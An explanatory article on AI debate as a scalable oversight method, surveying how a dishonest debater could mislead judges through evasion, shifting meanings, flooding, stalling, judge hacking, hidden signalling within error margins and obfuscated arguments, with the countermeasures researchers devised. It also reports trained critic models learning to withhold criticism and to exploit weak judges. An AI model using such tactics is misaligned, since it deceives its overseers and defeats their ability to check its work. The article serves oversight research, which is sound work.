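# Strategies a dishonest AI debater could use, and how dangerous each is

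## How AI debate works and what counts as an attack on it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which system earns a reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, the honest debater, who defends the correct answer truthfully, should beat the dishonest debater, who tries to win with a wrong answer or a misleading case. Whether it holds depends on what a dishonest debater can do under a given debate protocol, the rules by which the two sides argue and the judge decides.

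Debate is meant to address a limit of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to produce whatever they rate highly. Raters can reward only the quality they can see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but they could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system had flagged as faulty. The second system may itself be mistaken or lying, so the system that wrote the contract needs a chance to reply, and the critic needs a chance to answer that reply. In a debate, this exchange continues until the judge can settle the remaining disagreement.

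### The 2018 protocol

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and picks a winner. The judge's instruction might be to favour the side that said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

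The debaters are trained by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go and chess programs. One model plays both sides, and each round of training makes it more likely to produce the kind of statement that won. Because the two debaters are copies of each other, they are about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. Human judges cannot read every debate that training requires, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates in their place.

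"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the debater whose turn it is sees no statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since a judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, and then of Alaska after the passport objection, without knowing about the expedited service. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant, such as beaches, temperatures or the time of year. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "Hawaii", for example, Bob would have won,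 because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

### Why a short debate can stand for a huge argument

The full reason for preferring one destination is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through this tree. If both debaters are strong and always choose their most damaging reply, the path runs through the most contentious points on either side, and the result is evidence about all the branches the debaters didn't explore. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and infer who is probably the better player.

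Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how much debate reduces the judge's work. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 2ⁿ whole numbers are prime. The judge can test any one number for primality but cannot test them all. Alice must also state how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it and gives a count for each part, Bob again points to a false one, and after n rounds a single number remains for the judge to test. With n = 100, a hundred rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test replace about 10³⁰ tests.

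This compression works only if a debater loses once a single flaw is exposed. Irving and colleagues stated explicitly in 2018 that a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. Competitive debating between people instead penalises a speaker who leaves an argument unanswered. The 2018 rule spares the honest debater from rebutting every false claim, but it is demanding for the judge, who may still believe an emotionally powerful point after the debater who made it has lost on a duller one. The rule also suits arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence poorly, because the conclusion can still hold when one piece fails. For those arguments, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

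The theoretical result replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P, those that such algorithms can solve. If one system supplies an answer with supporting evidence and H only checks it, the pair can handle NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that is quick to check. Every further turn of debate adds a level. When the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question q, Alice can win exactly when this formula is true:

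∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on to the end, where H accepts her side. Formulas of this form can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it runs. This gives the theorem that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right verdict when optimal debaters argue for polynomially many turns. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on moves, and the simulation of a deterministic physical process over exponentially many steps.

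The judge does not need to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the number of judge queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. A judge query is one question the judge answers or one part of the transcript the judge checks. Supervision therefore takes less work, but a verdict can depend on very few checks, so an error in one of them may decide the outcome.

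### What the guarantee assumes

Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies that rest on two idealisations: the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge has limited powers but never makes a mistake.

The prime-counting debate shows why computing power matters. Bob wins only if he can tell which half of the range contains the false count, and the best method cited for an exact count takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With realistic resources, Bob would often have to guess. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between human experts, argues from similar cases that if the honest debater's computation is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could have verified with its own resources. The theorem also assumes optimal play, which training may never reach. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *AI safety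 via debate* (2018), acknowledges that self-play had worked well in Go and other games but came with no theoretical guarantee for debate.

The 2018 paper raised the problem of belief bias in judges, who may rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. It predicted that debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, and left it to experiments to find out whether people are above it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was low partly because the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief. Even after the debate, though,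 judges were wrong more than two times in five, while the theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors. Results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Both debaters must also want to win, and the guarantee lapses if they cooperate, because colluding debaters can tell matching lies that neither exposes.

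### From plain advocacy to stronger strategies

In the 2018 design, neither debater has to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and its designers hoped that training would lead both to the truth. Researchers testing the design usually assign one debater a wrong answer. That debater's natural strategy is plain advocacy, which means making the most persuasive direct case for the assigned side. Debate is designed to defeat plain advocacy of a wrong answer, because the case must contain a false step somewhere, and a direct case leaves that step where the opponent can attack it.

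A debater who is losing this way has reason to try lies and misleading statements, which can improve its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues compared the situation to that of a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight worsens the player's expected score but makes a win more likely, and only winning counts.

Their one experiment was tiny, but it already included two departures from plain advocacy. Two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels, three from each debater. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to reveal. Even so, it won on 11.1% of images when it had to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't have to commit to a digit, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win, it won on 25.6%. The looser condition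 for winning may explain part of that rise, but the paper emphasizes the liar's freedom to adapt its story to the moves already played.

The table lists the strategies that go beyond plain advocacy. "Crux" means the point on which the correct verdict depends.

| Strategy | What the dishonest debater does | Assumption it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the crux | Keeps the judge's attention away from the crux by evasion, flooding or reframing | Reliable judge: one who follows the dispute to the point that decides it |
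| Shifting meanings | Uses a word or claim in one sense when defending it and in another when drawing conclusions from it | Reliable judge: one who holds each statement to a single meaning |
| Obfuscated arguments | Builds an argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere but whose flaw neither can find at reasonable cost | Unlimited computation |
| Steering judge queries | Moves the debate towards questions that the judge will answer wrongly | Reliable judge: one free of error on every question the debate can reach |
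| Selective concession and selective truth | Gives up chosen points to gain credibility or move the dispute, or tells only those truths that mislead | Reliable judge: one who allows for what a debater leaves out |
| Judge hacking | Wins by exploiting the judge's errors as a reader, such as a taste for length | Reliable judge: one whose verdict follows the better case |

These attacks can overlap. Too much detail, for example, can hide the crux and also please a judge who likes long answers. Unlike the others, obfuscated arguments would work even on a judge who never errs.

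### Four tests of danger

We can judge how dangerous a strategy is by asking whether it beats the best honest play, how much effort it takes compared with refuting it, whether debaters have used it without being asked to, and whether a rule can stop it without unacceptable drawbacks. The fact that a strategy has worked on some occasion is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

A dishonest debater can win for several reasons, and not all of them are evidence against debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a close reading of 24 debates between AI models that a strong AI judge decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and the judge's own logical mistakes caused 11 of those errors, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 used questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.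 Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them in its own favour. In two more, the honest debater argued badly. Better arguments from the honest debater would probably have changed the result in those two debates, but fixing the logic errors requires a better judge.

Experiments can also make a strategy look too weak. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, cautions that its debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. It suggests putting debaters under more pressure to win, which may be practical only with capable AI debaters. For the same reason, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a demanding standard in *Writeup*, an account of expert debates at OpenAI in 2019. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, spending at most ten minutes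 per debate, and they wanted participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Their later rules let the dishonest side choose which disputed objection the debate would pursue, to avoid overestimating how well the protocol worked.

Comparing how much effort each debater needs goes back to the central claim of 2018. Irving and colleagues illustrated it with an informal game in which two people see a photograph, the judge does not, and one of them must lie about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle on the image contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another detail that fits his first lie. Lying took so much work that OpenAI usually limited how fast the judge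 could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. A dangerous strategy reverses this imbalance by letting the dishonest debater make an easy move that forces a long search or explanation on the honest one. The relevant resources include computation, words and the judge's attention, and a strategy may use little of one and a lot of another.

Human experts in a red-team exercise are told to deceive, so the strategies they invent show what is possible but not what the reward encourages. Evidence of that comes from strategies that arise unasked during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of such training unless designers restrict the debaters.

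Their restriction was a limit of 150 words on each critique. It worked, but it also left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors. Most remedies involve a similar trade-off between soundness, the guarantee that a wrong claim can always be defeated, and completeness, the guarantee that a correct claim can always be defended. A rule that strengthens soundness may take away arguments that the honest debater needs. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose dividing an argument into smaller subclaims and making the debater lose if the opponent can show that a few of them would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong. This rule makes flaws harder to hide, but it also prevents a debater from defending a true claim on the grounds that 50 of 99 published papers support it, because one mistaken paper would reverse the result.

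## Evasion and shifting meanings in debates between human experts

Much of the evidence about burying the crux and shifting meanings comes from OpenAI, where a small team held debates between people in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues used human experts as stand-ins for AI systems that know more than their judge. They reasoned that if a layperson's verdicts fail to reward a physicist for honest answers, such verdicts will probably fail with a superhuman model too. As a form of red-teaming, the team ran debates, looked for a dishonest tactic that worked, wrote a rule against it and ran more debates under the new rule. Barnes and Christiano reported on the continuation of this work in December 2020.

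The questions came mainly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require an understanding of concepts but little calculation. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. In each debate, one expert argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

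Good judges were hard to find. In the earliest format, debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters, and the crowd workers who judged the transcripts tended to rush. Debates didn't work reliably even when the judges were very capable, motivated people who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour judging. By late 2020 the team was screening judges with a short test. To pass, they had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected people who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem alone. A separate "question-definer", who saw neither the debate nor the answer, settled disputes about what a problem's wording meant.

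Neither report says how close judges came to the team's target of more than 90% correct verdicts. The team did most of the testing internally, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, Barnes called "experiments" a slightly strong word for the work. In August 2020, Barnes had appealed for outsiders skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The plan was to start with a few people and perhaps offer prizes for dishonest wins later. The programme therefore shows that certain tactics can defeat attentive judges, but not how often they succeed or whether the rules against them would work against a more determined opponent.

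### Evading the point in dispute

Debate works only if the honest debater can bring the discussion to the flaw and keep it there. In the early free-text debates, the dishonest debater often prevented this. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater claimed not to know what varying density meant and, in the same message, asked the honest debater to explain an apparent inconsistency. Barnes and colleagues describe this as stalling while trying to take control of the debate.

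A dishonest debater can change the question in one short message. To undo this, the honest debater must restate the original question, deal with the new one, and remind the judge that the original is still unanswered. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had received a reply, and in many debates each side ended up repeating the most attractive part of its case.

A judge who reads more carefully would not necessarily do better. When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake on a subject the judge doesn't understand, Barnes explained to Filan, the judge has no way of telling which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know which mistake is real. The team therefore replaced free text with structured recursion, which uses the debaters' knowledge to narrow the dispute:

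1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four claims and, together with the statement it supports, fits into 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the objections it has received.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of a new round, which follows the same steps.
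5. When no disputed objection remains, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Under these rules a debater can't escape an objection by changing the subject, because the debate then has to be about the objection. The judge also has less to keep in mind, since earlier rounds serve only as context for the last one.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater who is proven to have lied therefore loses, and the judge can accept any claim on which both sides agree. This assumption may be false when both debaters are models in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change which strategy is best, as long as honesty beats every kind of dishonesty, but they worry about how a model would learn that strategy. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a model gains nothing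 from becoming slightly less dishonest. A reader of their writeup replied that when both debaters lie, the more blatant liar will usually get caught first, which would push training somewhat toward honesty.

### True claims in a misleading framework

A dishonest debater can also hide the crux of a disagreement while answering every question. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims about each part. Objecting to any one claim fails because each is correct. Honest debaters did worst when they could only attack a framework that their dishonest opponents had set out persuasively.

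The interview with Filan included an everyday example. Filan grew up in Australia and is an Australian citizen, but he lives in the United States. If someone trying to find out where he lives asked whether he is Australian, the true answer, "yes", would wrongly suggest that he lives in Australia.

The team responded with two rules. The first made the format symmetrical, with both debaters presenting a constructive case simultaneously and attacking each other's, so the judge always sees the honest debater's own framework. The second, which Barnes and Christiano call meta-debate, adds a question to every round about which overall answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. If the dishonest debater's claims are true but don't support its conclusion, the honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and explain why the conclusion doesn't follow. Neither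 report measures how well this works. Its success depends on the judge understanding an explanation of how claims fit together, which may be harder than checking a single claim.

The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead had them choose the better of two answers to a question. Some sentences have no clear truth value, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king, and a true sentence can be useless for the purpose at hand. When judges compare answers, a debater can reply that "Filan is Australian" is a poor answer for someone who wants an address.

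However, "better" is a broad standard, and a dishonest debater can try to shift the dispute to the consequences of the verdict itself. Barnes told Filan that this happens in policy debate, an American school and university contest. Barnes recalled a team arguing that the judges had an ethical duty to vote for it because its answer would make policy debate more fun and so benefit students. Barnes doubted that a rule could simply forbid appeals to consequences, since questions about what someone should do depend on them.

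### Stalling and flooding

Recursion gave dishonest debaters a new way to stall. If chance decides which debater picks the next subject, the dishonest one can ask the same question every time they get to pick. The debate may then never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. A stalemate is a success for the dishonest side, because a method that usually ends without a winner is useless for supervision.

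Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a score penalty for recursion. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they would accept a small penalty to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater takes the penalty and chooses the next subject. If both would, a random draw decides between them. An honest debater who knows where the flaw lies can take the penalty several times, because exposing the flaw gains more than the penalties take away. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument will never find a flaw, so each penalty is a loss. The penalty must be small enough that an honest debater can still gain from following a long chain of claims to its end.

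The same payment might discourage debaters from saving their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody can answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitive debater, reports that critic models trained by self-play have learned to hold back criticism in this way, and recommends adopting policy debate's rule against new arguments in closing speeches. A commenter who researches AI debate suggested recursion payments as an alternative, since the other side could then buy another round to reply.

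Flooding, which means making more points than the opponent can answer, is a standard tactic in policy debate. Speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible, because unanswered points count against the other team. AI debate has no such penalty, so making many weak points only gives the honest debater more claims to attack. Barnes and colleagues also made flooding difficult with a 250-character limit, which allows only about 40 words.

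Flooding can still work if the judge gives credit for quantity. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The experimenters altered one side's case in one of four ways: adding a supporting reason, adding jargon, adding fallacies, or moving earlier facts within the argument to anchor the judge's thinking. Taken together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The extra reason had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, although none of the four changes had a statistically significant effect by itself.

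Two features of the study probably make the tactics look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if the change had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none of them the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody responded to the added material. Under structured recursion, the opponent could have challenged the extra reason and made the whole debate depend on it.

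### One phrase with two meanings

Short statements and narrow rounds protect the judge from evasion and flooding, but they also make it easier to shift meanings. A debater with 250 characters can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely, and each new round separates a claim from the context that helped fix its meaning. The judge can't simply penalise vagueness, because the honest debater has the same character limit and will be vague too.

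In the general form of the tactic that Barnes and colleagues describe, the dishonest debater tries to establish a false conclusion Y by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two reasonable readings. One, X₁, is true but doesn't imply Y, and the other, X₂, implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges X, the debater claims to have meant X₁. If the opponent challenges the step from X to Y, the debater claims to have meant X₂. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

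The example that revealed the problem was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escaped, the iceberg would float lower and its displacement would rise, so the tub would overflow. Displacement is the amount of water an object pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing, so the total displacement hardly changes and the tub doesn't overflow. The ice alone does displace more than before, because more of it has to sink below the surface to replace the volume the bubble took up there.

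| Meaning of "the iceberg" | X: "its displacement increases" | "X implies Y", where Y is "the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | Doesn't follow |
| The ice together with its air | False | Follows |

No single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both halves of the argument work. Suppose the honest debater challenges X by arguing that the total displacement stays the same. The dishonest debater replies that "the iceberg" meant the ice, which does displace more. If the honest debater instead challenges the step from X to Y, arguing that the ice can displace more without raising the water, the dishonest debater replies that the phrase meant the ice and the air together. The recursive debate follows only one of these challenges, so in the final round the judge sees a defensible claim and may not notice that the other half of the argument needs a different meaning.

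The honest debater could explain the switch to the judge by describing how an earlier round used the phrase, how the current round uses it and why the difference matters, all within the character limit. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy concepts. Asking for clarification helps when a phrase has only two meanings, but this one had more, and ruling out one ambiguity may leave another that the dishonest debater can use just as well. "Displacement" could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water displaced by the ice's weight, and it could include displaced air. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air.

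A formal version of the problem shows why extra questions may not be enough. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory holds more data than the judge can read. The dishonest debater describes the memory at the start, middle and end of some stretch of the computation. If the descriptions were exact, the honest debater could pick the half that contains an error, as in the prime-counting debate. But when they are vague, exponentially many middle states may fit the start and exponentially many others the end, even though no single state fits both. The honest debater then can't work out which half to challenge without asking an impractical number of questions.

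### How cross-examination forces a commitment

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. Having to commit to a claim had already hampered the liar in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues. In a debate about physics, however, the list would have to cover every question an opponent might ask. Barnes told Filan that the solution came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss. It was to put the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

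In cross-examination, a debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters about it. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote that text, replies within the same limit. The debater can ask about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. The exchange happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on replies that nobody quotes.

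In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Barnes and colleagues work through three cases:

- If the copy usually answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y. More displacement by the ice doesn't mean that more water is displaced in total, and the quoted answer prevents the dishonest debater from bringing the air back in.
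- If the copy usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, pointing out that the air has escaped.
- If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater rephrases the question to meet the stated difficulty. Further refusals become evidence of evasion that the judge can see.

Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. If each copy picks one of the two meanings with equal probability, the chance that ten copies all agree is about 0.2%. Even if a copy gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the honest debater has about a 65% chance of getting at least one contradictory answer in ten tries. Vague replies also hurt the dishonest debater. If a copy won't say whether a claim is true, the debater can't easily rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the reply.

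Barnes and colleagues give a smaller example in which the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater reaches five by adding three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice. Asked to restate "between 5 and 10" with inequality signs, the copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the honest debater challenges the count of two. If the copy had included 5 in the range, the honest debater would have challenged adding the two counts together.

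This procedure suits language models better than people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that one can run several copies of a model, or remove the earlier messages of the debate from its context before asking the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to "true" or "false".

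In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe that it is larger. Cross-examination helps because the debaters no longer have to describe huge objects to the judge. Suppose the dishonest debater has settled on what the memory contains at every step of the long computation, and its copies would usually report any given bit of that memory correctly. The honest debater can then proceed as if the dishonest debater had written out the whole computation, and lead the debate to a single incorrect step. That step involves only a few bits, so the judge can see that it is wrong unless the dishonest debater changes one of them. If it does, the honest debater can quote a copy of it from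 the beginning of the debate that gave the old value.

Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more modest result for debaters with limited resources. One debater writes out a computation of T steps, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements needed is the same for any T. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the entire computation and check it.

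### What cross-examination leaves open

The OpenAI team couldn't copy its human debaters, so it tried to create the same incentives in other ways. In one version, if an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the relevant round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. That relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. The other version used teams of two. When a debater was questioned, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the same question, and the questioner's partner tried to guess which answer came from that teammate. A correct guess won the debate. A reader of the writeup noticed that blind guessing succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to win less than half the time should call for a guess. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they described it. Their impression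 that cross-examination helps therefore comes partly from debates in which people agreed to follow the spirit of the rule.

The honest debater must also be able to predict what the dishonest copy will say. Barnes and colleagues assume that two copies of one model know the same things. Another reader objected that the copies may work on different parts of a problem, just as two identical people with separate puzzles would each learn only about their own. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their learned parameters, but it is uncertain whether this would work.

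Training might also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another but remain unpredictable to an opponent that is itself a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates can't coordinate secretly, and they lose if they choose different moves. If a team plays predictably, the other team can beat it, but if its members choose at random, they will often disagree. The researchers suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. If so, we couldn't use the theory to predict where self-play ends up.

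Barnes and colleagues think that a subtler form of evasion, mixing vague and inconsistent answers, could still defeat cross-examination. They also think a debater could use the questioning itself to cause confusion and force a draw. They worked out their defence only for ambiguities that a single question can resolve, and call their argument for harder cases "hand-wavy".

Even a debater that gives accurate answers and wins with a correct conclusion can influence the judge in unwanted ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol in which one debater estimates a probability at each step and the other can challenge the estimate. Human judgements vary, so the protocol must tolerate small errors. If errors in individual judgements can change the final probability by at most the same amount, the tolerance is about 1 in 600. The debater can shift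 many estimates slightly within that margin to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent bias across several rounds, which leaves less room for this but gives the judge more work. Their result is mathematical and doesn't show that models do this, or that such signals would change what a person believes.

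Cross-examination is most useful when the honest debater knows which answer would expose the flaw. Once the ambiguity problem seemed to be under control, the OpenAI team began to encounter arguments so large that the honest debater didn't know which part to question, despite knowing that the conclusion was wrong.

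## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In one of the 2019 debates, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both jets must travel equally far, because any difference could drive a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had a plausible argument that one jet would go farther. It used Bernoulli's principle, that if a fluid loses no energy, its pressure at a given height is lower where it flows faster. The principle seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther. Both arguments assumed that the water loses no energy but reached opposite conclusions, so one had to be wrong. Barnes was fairly sure that the mistake was in the Bernoulli argument but couldn't find it.

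Cross-examination couldn't have helped, because one person was playing both parts and the dishonest side knew nothing that the honest side didn't. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument as a whole, since it is simpler. But Barnes and colleagues wanted each verdict to depend on one small claim, because they thought this was more likely to work on unfamiliar subjects than asking a judge to weigh two large arguments.

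### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument has many steps, nearly all of them true, and a few false ones that invalidate the conclusion. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, and the argument has too many steps to check one by one. If the judge asks about a particular step, the honest debater can only say that it has a small chance of being false.

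An honest argument for a correct conclusion may be just as long, and it may also depend on every step being right. A dishonest opponent can then insist that one of the steps is wrong while claiming not to know which.

| | Obfuscated argument for a wrong answer | Long honest argument for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is correct |
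| What neither can point out | The false steps, which exist | A false step, because none exists |
| What the critic tells the judge | There is a mistake somewhere (true) | There is a mistake somewhere (false) |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | Almost always a true step | Always a true step |

No simple rule for the judge handles both obfuscated arguments and honest but complicated ones. If the judge accepts every argument the opponent can't find a flaw in, as the 2019 rules required, obfuscated arguments win and debate loses soundness. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it hides a flaw, honest debaters can't defend complicated truths and debate loses completeness. Calling a draw would help the dishonest side, as it does with stalling.

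The honest debater could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that the opponent could find a flaw if one existed. Sometimes that isn't true, or the honest debater doesn't know whether it is. In other cases, the honest debater knows it only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate.

Several years earlier, Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano observed that people debating in ordinary language could often construct such arguments. This suggested that a dishonest debater could use them on many kinds of question.

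### How to build an obfuscated argument

A construction in formal logic shows how a debater can defend a false statement without knowing where the argument fails. The notation "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides consider equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

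1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together, the claims A and "A ⇒ F" would prove F. Because F is false, "A ⇒ F" is true exactly when A is false. So one of the two claims must be false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

The honest debater has to challenge one of them anyway. To defend A, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement, B. Claiming B and "B ⇒ A" would be risky, because if A is true and B is false, this adds a false claim to a part of the argument that had none. The debater instead claims "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. A third statement, C, supports "A ⇒ F" in the same way. The argument now rests on four claims:

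- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims at the bottom of the argument without adding a false one. After ten rounds, one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims is false. The honest debater has chosen between two claims ten times, each time with an even chance of choosing the one that leads to the false claim, and so has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Otherwise, the debate ends with the honest debater attacking a true claim.

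The dishonest debater has to write only two claims per round, or 20 in all, but the honest debater might have to examine all 1,024 claims at the bottom to be sure of refuting the argument.

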